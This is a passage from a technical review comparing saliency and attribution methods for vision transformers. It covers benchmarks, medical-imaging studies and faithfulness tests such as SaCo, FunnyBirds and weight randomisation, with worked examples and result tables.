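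### Assumptions and groups that make explanations informative

The theorem allows for any function in a broad class, and a trained network may be better behaved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations give a user no useful information about an arbitrary function, but become informative if the function is known to be robust or simple. In the brightness example, a value of 1 means the average slope is 1. If the slope never varies by more than 0.5 along the path, it must be at least 0.5 at full brightness, so darkening the patch slightly must lower the score. The function *g* does not meet this condition, because its slope goes from 3 to −1. Applying the result to ViT-B/16 would require a similar bound on the network.

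*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about correlated inputs, showing that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rely on different features. If two goldfish always appear together in the training images, one trained network may rely on the left fish and another on the right. A ranking that is faithful to each network must change from one to the other, so it can't be stable. This is a problem for claims about what networks of a certain type use, but less of a problem for explaining a single fixed network, because the ranking only has to be right for that network.

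*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' work, it also proves a positive result, that scores for groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail. When the network needs only one of the two goldfish, the pair gets a score of 1 and the gravel gets 0, which correctly predicts what happens when both fish are deleted. But the pair also gets 1 when the network needs both fish, so telling the two cases apart requires the effects of deleting each fish alone.

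*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that asking which of two explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms someone prefers. That applies to dividing a score of 1 between two fish, but the effect of blacking out a particular patch or pair of patches doesn't depend on axioms, and anyone can check it by running the network. Checking every combination is difficult because an image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and redundant evidence may involve more than two patches.

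## Thirteen methods compared on eight networks

The hand-worked examples show why methods can disagree, but not how much they disagree on trained networks. Most published comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method, who test it on a few networks. Nishankar and colleagues instead ran 13 existing methods on eight networks in their August 2026 benchmark, using the same images and measures throughout. The benchmark leaves out ViT-CX, CAAP, TIS and ViT Shapley, so occlusion, RISE and LIME are the only methods in it that hide parts of the image.

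### Methods, networks and measures

The 1,000 test images come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an exact outline of each object. Each method explains the class that the network predicted. The methods belong to four families:

- Gradient methods: plain gradients, input × gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of the noisy gradients that SmoothGrad averages) and GradientSHAP (an average of gradients at random points between a baseline and the image).
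- Class activation maps: Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location separately using higher-order derivatives.
- Attention methods: rollout and AttnLRP.
- Perturbation methods: occlusion, RISE and LIME.

ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network. The others are ViT-B/16, the hierarchical transformers Swin-B and PVT-v2-B2, MaxViT-S (which alternates attention within small blocks and across a grid that spans the image), MobileViT-v2 (a mix of convolution and attention), and two sizes of EfficientViT, B1 and B2. EfficientViT uses linear attention, a form that omits the softmax and takes less compute. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because rollout needs a [CLS] token and AttnLRP has no published rules for the attention in the other networks.

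The researchers measured stability by altering each image slightly three times, recomputing the map each time and keeping the largest change. Sparseness is near 0 for a uniform map and near 1 for a map concentrated on a few pixels.

### Results on ViT-B/16

The times below are averages over all the networks on which a method ran.

| Method | Pointing Game | Instability (lower is better) | Sparseness | Milliseconds per map |
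|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.706 | 27 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.677 | 0.870 | 1,488 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | 0.406 | 21 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | 0.692 | 57 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 0.995 | 0.476 | 11,011 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 16.413 | 0.783 | 40 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.023 | 670 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | 1.420 | 0.660 | 33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 2.692 | 0.640 | 32 |
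| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 1.110 | 0.650 | 480 |
| Input × gradient | 0.64 | 3.291 | 0.677 | 22 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.176 | 0.593 | 24 |

Grad-CAM found the labelled object most often. Rollout and three of the gradient methods barely beat the random point's 0.61, and Grad-CAM++ did worse.

Rollout and RISE were the most stable methods, but they also produced the flattest maps, and a map that hardly varies across the image has little room to change. RISE's sparseness of 0.023 is surprisingly low, because the paper describes rescaling every map to a minimum of 0, which would remove the high baseline of a RISE map and leave clear contrast. The low score suggests that the baseline remained.

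Grad-CAM's instability of 1.939 is doubtful. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with their own code, Grad-CAM averaged 0.27, which would make it nearly as stable as RISE instead of less stable than LIME. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer, although they report using the same layer for both runs.

The result for Grad-CAM++ held up better. It averaged 18.1 in the repeat, but its median was only 2.0, so a few images with changes as large as 523 produced most of the average. The method divides by a sum of second and third derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when attention links all the tokens at once, the terms of this sum can cancel, leaving a divisor close to zero. On Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

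The perturbation methods were the slowest, though the order among them depends on their settings. Occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE here, but with the 441 positions that Petsiuk and colleagues used, it would need far fewer runs than RISE, which uses thousands of masks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods offer little practical gain for the time they take, but they base this on localisation and stability, not faithfulness.

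### Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT

The next table shows some of the methods' scores on each network. The first four columns of scores are from the Pointing Game, and the last two are from the energy-based Pointing Game, a stricter measure.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
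| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

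Grad-CAM's score falls to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score of a random point. Occlusion hits the object in 88% of images on the same network, so the network does respond to the object's pixels and the Grad-CAM map is at fault. HiLRP also found the object in nearly every image when its developers tested it on this network.

Nishankar and colleagues traced the problem to flat feature maps. On 20 images, they measured how much the strength of the final features varied from place to place, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin.

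Grad-CAM adds up feature maps with positive and negative weights, so its heatmap can peak in the wrong place when the maps are nearly flat. Suppose one map is 5.0 at the fish and 5.2 in a corner, another is 4.0 and 3.9, and their weights are 1 and −1.25. The fish gets 5.0 − 5.0 = 0 and the corner gets 5.2 − 4.875 = 0.325. The large values nearly cancel, and the small differences between the two places put the peak in the corner.

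Nishankar and colleagues attribute the flatness to linear attention, which gives every location access to the whole image. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because attention in ViT-B/16 also reaches the whole image, yet Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there. The researchers did not test whether making the features less flat would fix the map. They also acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of architecture and size, since the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters.

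### How well do rankings carry over between networks?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network, then calculated the rank correlation for each pair of networks. The correlations averaged 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17, so a method's rank on a convolutional network is a poor guide to its rank on a transformer.

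Part of this disagreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored 0.92 or higher, so small differences decide their order. The sample may also have been smaller than 1,000 images on some networks. On the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores are multiples of 0.02, which is what 50 images would produce. With 1,000 images, about half the scores should end in an odd digit. Even with 50 images, Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 would be far too large to be chance, but chance could explain many of the smaller differences in rank.

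Grad-CAM comes first or joint first on five of the eight networks, but SmoothGrad has the best average rank because it never fails badly. In the paper's significance test, SmoothGrad localised significantly better than plain gradients and input × gradient, but did not differ significantly from any other method, including the three perturbation methods.

### The energy-based Pointing Game

The labelled boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, which makes the ordinary Pointing Game easy. The energy-based version, like the energy scores in the DAVE tests, measures the share of a map's total value that falls on the object, but it counts only the area inside the object's exact outline, not the whole box.

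Suppose a fish covers two of an image's ten patches. A map gives them 1.0 and 0.2 and gives each of the other eight 0.3. Its peak is on the fish, so it scores a hit in the ordinary Pointing Game. Its energy score is 1.2/(1.2 + 2.4) = 0.33. A flat map would have an energy score of 0.2, the fish's share of the image.

A flat map would have an energy score of 0.18, and the best score on any network was 0.60. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game score, its energy scores were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so about half of each map's total value lay outside the object. VarGrad's energy score matched or beat Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM scored only 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, which confirms that it failed there.

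Nishankar and colleagues treat the energy score as their main measure of localisation, but they computed it only for four gradient methods and the two class activation methods because perturbation maps take so long to produce. The benchmark therefore can't show how occlusion, RISE or LIME compare with Grad-CAM on this stricter measure.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation tests whether a map predicts the effect of removing pixels. The researcher picks a random set of pixels *S*, replaces them, and records how much the class score falls. After repeating this with many sets, the researcher correlates the falls with the map's totals for the same sets:

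$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \text{map}_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } S})\Big)$$

A score of 1 would mean the totals predict the falls perfectly, up to scale. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets of 224 pixels per image. Every average in the benchmark lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test across the networks found no evidence that any method did better than another (*p* = 0.57).

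These results look like noise. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image and is scattered across it, so removing a set may barely change the output. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, the same as for correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated random numbers. The measure might separate the methods with larger sets or more repetitions, but the researchers left testing this for future work.

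The benchmark's second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time in order of importance. On ViT-B/16, RISE (0.089) and occlusion (0.079) had the highest scores and rollout had the lowest (−0.120). But results changed sign between networks, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods were no longer significant after correction for testing five measures (*p* = 0.055), so the benchmark does not show which method is most faithful.

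### ViT-CX against relevance and gradient methods

A smaller comparison from November 2026 does include ViT-CX. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, introduce a method that explains a class with a short list of recurring parts, each worth a few points. To test it, they also ran nine existing methods on one ViT-B/16, using 43 pictures of beagles and 49 of school buses. On each image, they kept the same area from every map, about a quarter of the picture on average, and measured two things:

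- Box precision is the percentage of the kept area that lies inside the labelled box.
- The replacement effect comes from filling the kept area with the same pixels from a picture of something else. It is the percentage of cases in which the prediction changes, minus the percentage when the same shape is replaced elsewhere in the image.

| Method | Beagle: precision | Beagle: replacement | Bus: precision | Bus: replacement |
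|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 90.1 | 88 | 87.2 | 83 |
| LeGrad | 98.3 | 72 | 96.5 | 74 |
| Gradient and attention (2021) | 92.7 | 71 | 82.5 | 43 |
| ViT-CX | 95.1 | 51 | 86.2 | 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.5 | 50 | 64.3 | 37 |
| RISE | 90.6 | 42 | 74.8 | 22 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.7 | 14 | 64.1 | 9 |
| A disk in the centre | 95.7 | 24 | 81.6 | 6 |

ViT-CX did better than RISE and Grad-CAM on both measures. But AttnLRP, which never alters the image, was better than ViT-CX at finding pixels whose replacement changes the prediction. The samples were small, but the 95% intervals on beagles are far apart, at 80 to 95 for AttnLRP and 37 to 65 for ViT-CX. AttnLRP may select the influential pixels more precisely because it assigns values to single pixels, while ViT-CX uses smooth masks. Damage from scattered replacements explains little of AttnLRP's lead, because replacing the same shape elsewhere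 changed only 10% of predictions, compared with 38% for integrated gradients on beagles.

A plain disk in the middle of the picture, which uses no information from the network, had a precision of 95.7% on beagles, higher than every existing method except LeGrad. The replacement test separates the disk from the better methods much more clearly than precision does. Grad-CAM did poorly here but scored 0.93 in the larger benchmark, although both studies took its map from just before the last attention step.

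### Chest X-rays in 2023

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, used measures that need no outlines of the disease, even though localisation scores are especially tempting in medicine, where doctors can draw such outlines. They trained a ViT-Base model that sorted chest X-rays into COVID-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs with 95.4% accuracy. On 300 test images, 100 from each class, they compared Chefer and colleagues' 2020 relevance method with two baselines, LIME and attention rollout.

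| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Attention rollout | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| LIME | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The relevance method did best on both measures, but the baselines were weak. The researchers kept only the two most important superpixels in each LIME map and set every other pixel to zero, which discards most of what LIME measured. For rollout, they took the absolute value of each correlation because its map does not depend on the class, but this makes even random results positive. If correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, their absolute values average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, which match the figures reported for rollout.

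The relevance method's score also varied by class: it was 0.22 for healthy lungs and 0.07 for COVID-19, the diagnosis that an explanation would most need to support. The study is an early example of testing medical explanations quantitatively, but it doesn't establish that relevance methods are generally more faithful than perturbation methods.

### Tissue slides, endoscopy and X-rays from several hospitals

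On tissue slides, perturbation methods came out ahead. Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, explained a vision transformer that detects breast cancer cells in lymph nodes. Each slide is so large that software cuts it into tiles and classifies them separately. These are average scores per tile:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
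|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.984 | 0.295 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.975 | 0.251 |
| Attention rollout | 0.879 | 0.532 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.877 | 0.712 |
| Random | 0.809 | 0.803 |

A pathologist who examined the maps also found that RISE and ViT Shapley covered the tumour areas best, while rollout highlighted empty background and integrated gradients picked out only some of the cancer cells. ViT Shapley took about 14 seconds for a typical slide with 283 tumour tiles and RISE about 16 minutes, but ViT Shapley first needed about three days of training. Rahnfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these tests favour removal-based methods, and did not test a relevance method.

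In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026), Grad-CAM located polyps, which are growths in the bowel, better than attention rollout or LIME did. The study compared maps from a ViT-B/16 with experts' outlines of the polyps in endoscopy images. Grad-CAM's energy score was 0.575 on 500 images, where a flat map would score 0.154. Rollout scored 0.325 on the same images, and LIME, tested on only 50 of them, scored the same. By contrast, *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM on four medical datasets, and that methods designed for transformers did better than both.

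Asare and colleagues also tested whether maps reveal that a network relies on a shortcut. Many of the bowel images contain a small green inset showing the position of the endoscope. The inset does not show disease, but it appears much more often in some classes than in others. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all gave the inset more weight than its area would predict, but blacking it out lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM gave the inset less weight than its area would predict, but blacking it out lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, from 93.3% to 89.3%. Neither drop was statistically significant with 149 images, so this does not prove that the transformer relied on the inset more. A third network, MobileViT-S, had a significant drop of 9.4 points, but the researchers did not measure how much weight its maps gave the inset.

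On chest X-rays, even a correctly placed map may be little help in spotting a classifier's mistakes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a ViT-B/16 on X-rays from one US hospital and tested it there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Where radiologists had outlined the disease, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline in 38% of cases. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline in 89%.

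Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. On the transformer, the LIME and SHAP measurements broadly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM's agreed with them only weakly, at 0.08 to 0.22. None of the three methods helped much to distinguish correct findings from false alarms. LIME and SHAP scored between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the training hospital, Grad-CAM scored 0.52 and the network's own confidence scored 0.66. These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful, because a network can base its output on the lungs and still be wrong.

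## Tests in which the right explanation is known or can be checked

Many comparisons of explanation methods rely on Deletion and Insertion scores, which may favour some methods by design. RISE and occlusion make their maps by hiding parts of the image, much as these tests do, so a good score may partly reflect the shared procedure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of language models, argues that a method that sets features to zero should in theory get the best possible Deletion and Insertion scores, because it directly measures the same effect as the tests.

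However, an explanation method that uses the same removal procedure as the test does not necessarily score best. In a cumulative removal test on BERT, You et al. found that relevance propagation outperformed explanations based on single deletions.

The replacement value can also determine which explanation method scores best. Suppose two patches have values *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, and the class score is 3*a* + *b* = 8. Setting *b* to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting *a* to zero lowers it by 3, so the best map ranks *b* first, as gradient × input does. If the test instead lowers each patch's value by 1, the score falls by 3 for *a* and by 1 for *b*, so the best map ranks *a* first, as the plain gradient does.

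*Back to the Baseline* gives a similar result for linear models in general. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal when the test sets pixels to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds uniform noise.

On ResNet-50, Insertion rankings were much more stable than Deletion rankings across 11 replacement values, but this stability may come from a flaw in the Insertion score. About 80% of the score came from steps in which the image was still very unlike normal images, so it may mostly reward maps that quickly make the image look normal to the network again.

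### A map built from the scores

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, took the overlap between methods and tests to its logical end. Their method, MDA, uses the scores themselves to build the map:

1. Start with a blurred image and restore the patch that raises the class probability most. Repeat until the probability reaches 90% of its value for the whole image. On ViT-B/16 this took 48 of the 196 patches on average.
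2. Start again with a black image and add the patch that gives the lowest probability. Repeat until every patch outside the first group has a place, with those added earliest ranked as least important.
3. Put the first group at the top of the ranking. Then give each patch a value so that the running total follows the probability curves as closely as possible without changing the order.

To save time, each step considers only 28 candidate patches, which come from the ranking of an existing attention method. A map still takes 13 seconds on ViT-B/16. These are the results for some of the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images:

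| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.856 | 0.232 | 0.624 |
| TIS | 0.761 | 0.196 | 0.565 |
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 0.741 | 0.232 | 0.508 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.241 | 0.496 |
| ViT-CX | 0.722 | 0.236 | 0.486 |

MDA scores best on Insertion by a wide margin but does worse than TIS on Deletion. Walker and colleagues attribute this to step 1, which sets the top of the ranking to suit Insertion. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods that did well on one of the two scores did poorly on the other.

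Walker and colleagues defend MDA with measures that it doesn't optimise. On ViT-B/32, its maps overlapped with object outlines more than those of the next best method, with an IoU of 0.702 against 0.653. However, they adjusted the spread of the maps to suit this test. MDA also did best when they removed pixels in order and recorded accuracy, but that test is nearly the same as Deletion and Insertion, with accuracy in place of probability.

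Removal tests need no human labels, and *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) argues that they are better than localisation scores, which may have little to do with how the network classifies. Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer on Deletion and Insertion and describe it as "causally grounded" because it learns from the network's responses to altered images.

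This defence is sound for the specific effect that each test measures. A map with a high Insertion score correctly identifies patches that restore the prediction in a blurred image, but the score is much weaker evidence about what would happen if patches were removed in another way.

### Retraining the network before the test

Another way to improve removal tests is to train the network on damaged images. Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. But the shape of the removed areas can reveal the class, a problem that Covert and colleagues also met. Each explanation method also gets its own retrained network, so the test no longer compares explanations of the same network.

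*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network only once, on images with random parts missing. During the test, it deletes a random selection of the highlighted pixels, never removing more of the image than was missing during fine-tuning.

They then checked whether the tests could rank maps correctly. They replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of a map with noise, which gave six maps whose correct order was known. A score of 1 means that a test ranked the maps in the correct order, and −1 means the exact reverse. For Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, ordinary removal scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60 when the tests deleted the highest-ranked pixels. All three scored 1 when they kept those pixels and deleted the others. On a second dataset, ordinary removal scored 0.97 for Grad-CAM maps, so it doesn't always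 fail this badly.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use a milder form of removal. They divide each image into 16 squares and fine-tune the network on a mixture of whole images and images with one random square missing. In the test, they delete each square in turn and calculate the rank correlation between the resulting falls in the logit and the map's totals for the squares. The ranking of methods barely depended on what replaced the deleted square. Rankings with random noise and blur correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking from a constant colour.

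On ViT-B/16, Chefer and colleagues' 2020 relevance method and a version of integrated gradients did best, and rollout ranked in the middle. Most methods scored lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, where the best score for a method that works on any standard network was only 0.25. The maps were therefore poor predictors of the effect of deleting a single square.

This test can't fairly evaluate occlusion, which would score a perfect 1 if it deleted the same squares. It also misses redundant evidence, and it evaluates explanations of a fine-tuned network instead of the original. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the network only slightly, since ViT-B/16's accuracy on whole images rose only from 81.4% to 82.7%.

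### Comparing groups of pixels one at a time

The Deletion test removes the lowest-ranked pixels last, so it never measures their effect on an otherwise intact image. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, avoid this with a measure called SaCo. They sort the pixels by saliency, divide them into ten equal groups, and replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the others intact.

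SaCo then compares every pair of groups. If the group with more saliency also causes the larger fall in probability, the difference in saliency counts in the map's favour. Otherwise it counts against the map. With *s*<sub>i</sub> for the total saliency of group *i*, numbered from most to least salient, the score is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

where σ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if removing group *i* lowers the probability at least as much as removing group *j*, and −1 if it doesn't.

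Suppose three groups have saliencies of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group correctly ranks above the other two, so the saliency differences of 3 and 5 count as positive. The second and third are in the wrong order, so their difference of 2 counts as negative. The score is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

Random maps should score about 0, and they did in the experiments. The older removal measures didn't separate random maps as clearly, and sometimes ranked them above established methods. In a photograph of a linnet, removing the first 30% of pixels in a random order lowered the probability by more than 0.9, about as much as following a real explanation's order did.

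The results below are averages over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B on ImageNet. ATTCAT combines token activations with gradients and attention.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and attention (2021) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
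| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Full LRP, older rules | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The methods that combine attention with gradients did best. With ten groups, adding gradients to last-layer attention raised its score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. CP-LRP did no better than a random map, although it came close to the top in Achtibat and colleagues' tests with the γ-rule. Noise from a different propagation rule might explain the difference.

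The number of groups affects the ranking. ATTCAT ranks sixth with five groups, but with 20 it nearly ties for first. SaCo is also unreliable when evidence is redundant. If an image shows two goldfish, either of which is enough for the prediction, and they fall into different groups, tiny fluctuations determine whether the map gains or loses points. Wu and colleagues tested no masking methods, so their results don't show how ViT-CX or RISE would compare.

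A method's measured improvement can also differ between SaCo and other tests. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) reports gains over the 2021 method of 10.5–34.8% on SaCo but 1.8–10.8% on a test that removes pixels cumulatively.

### FunnyBirds: removing a beak without leaving a hole

Computer-generated images avoid the replacement problem, because software can redraw a scene without one of its parts. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Removing the beak leaves a complete picture of a bird without a beak. Some of the 50,000 training images also lack parts, so the network is trained on such birds too.

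The researchers trained a ViT-B/16 that classified 98% of the test images correctly. They then scored explanations on three properties:

- Completeness combines several checks. For example, keeping only the parts that the map marks as important should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it.
- Correctness is the rank correlation between each part's saliency and the fall in the logit when that part is removed, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.
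- Contrastivity tests whether the map changes appropriately with the class. The researchers pick two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image, and check that each species' map favours the parts it shares. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
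| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | n/a |
| LIME | 0.90 | n/a | n/a |

The 2020 relevance method has the best average, but RISE is best at predicting how much each part matters. RISE's lead can't come from using the same replacement value as the test, because RISE uses black masks and the test redraws the bird. However, RISE leads the relevance method by only 0.05, and the correctness of integrated gradients changed by 0.03 when the researchers retrained the ViT and repeated the test.

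Grad-CAM's contrastivity was no better than guessing on the transformer, although it was 0.93 on VGG16, a convolutional network. Rollout has no contrastivity score because its map is the same for every class. LIME is missing two scores because the researchers treated its explanation as a list of important regions without values, even though LIME calculates a coefficient for each region.

The correct answer in FunnyBirds is still partly a matter of definition. Two or three parts may be enough to identify a species, in which case removing any one of them may have little effect. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part at a time assumes a simplified model that treats each part separately, and that the birds don't represent all the difficulties of real photographs.

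They see their tests as a partial substitute for studies with human participants, who can judge whether an explanation is useful but not whether it correctly describes a complex network. The pathologist in Rahnfeld and colleagues' study, for example, could confirm that a map covered the tumour, but not that the network had used those cells.

### Watermarks and other shortcuts

A network that relies on a shortcut, such as a watermark that often appears with one class, offers another check. A faithful map should highlight the watermark. Kang and colleagues looked for such cases in ImageNet by removing single tokens. They then compared the effects of tokens inside and outside the labelled box in two ways:

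$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean effect outside}}{\text{mean effect inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest effect outside}}{\text{largest effect inside}}$$

A value above 1 means the tokens outside the box matter more. Suppose the mean effect is 0.001 outside the box and 0.004 inside, but one outside token, on a watermark, has an effect of 0.06, while the strongest token on the object has an effect of 0.03. A-TSI is then 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, which suggests the network relies on the object, while M-TSI is 0.06/0.03 = 2, which reveals the effect of the watermark.

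Kang and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture relied on such cues to very different degrees, depending on how they had been trained. In some classes, many images had cues outside the box, including watermarks and background artefacts, that strongly influenced several networks.

Like other methods that remove one thing at a time, this one can miss a redundant shortcut, such as a watermark that the network would use only if the object were absent. Evidence outside the box may also come from a part of the object that the box cuts off, rather than from a shortcut.

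These experiments find shortcuts but don't establish which explanation methods reveal them, because nobody knew in advance what the network used. A stricter test would add a watermark to the training images of one class, confirm that adding or removing it controls the prediction, and then compare the maps. Liu and Chen did something similar by planting hidden pathways in language models. For vision transformers, Asare and colleagues' bowel images with a green inset provide a closer match to this test, but the inset was already in the data.

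### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

An explanation should change if the network loses what it has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, usually one layer at a time from the output downwards, and comparing the new explanation maps with the originals. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. According to the summary in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, some methods worked independently of what the network had learned, which suggests that they detect structure in the image.

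The best known failure was guided backpropagation, which changes the usual gradient calculation by discarding negative values at each ReLU. Relevance rules that follow only positive contributions can fail in a similar way. In the earlier two-unit example, the first unit received 6 from the fish and 2 from the gravel, the second received 4 and −2, and the logit was the first unit plus twice the second. Suppose a random output layer now subtracts three times the second unit instead:

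| Rule | Output layer | Fish | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic relevance rule | trained | 14 | −2 |
| Basic relevance rule | random | −6 | 8 |
| Positive contributions only | trained | 83% | 17% |
| Positive contributions only | random | 75% | 25% |

With the random layer, the fish lowers the logit and the gravel raises it. The basic rule shows this reversal, but the positive-only rule still gives most of the relevance to the fish. The γ-rule used in AttnLRP and HiLRP is a milder version of the positive-only rule, so a large γ could make their maps less sensitive to the upper layers too.

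In 2023, Binder and colleagues replied that the test is a poor way to rank methods. A map of random noise passes easily, because it changes completely every time. They also showed that parts of the network with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random. A correct map should therefore change only partly, and the test could penalise a method for producing one.

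Xie and colleagues report that ViT-CX passes the test. This is expected, because its scores come from running the network on masked images. If the output layer is random, all the masks may get similar scores, and the coverage correction then leaves a nearly flat map before rescaling. The masks come from embeddings below the output layer, so without that correction the map could still trace the outline of the fish even when the network could no longer recognise it.
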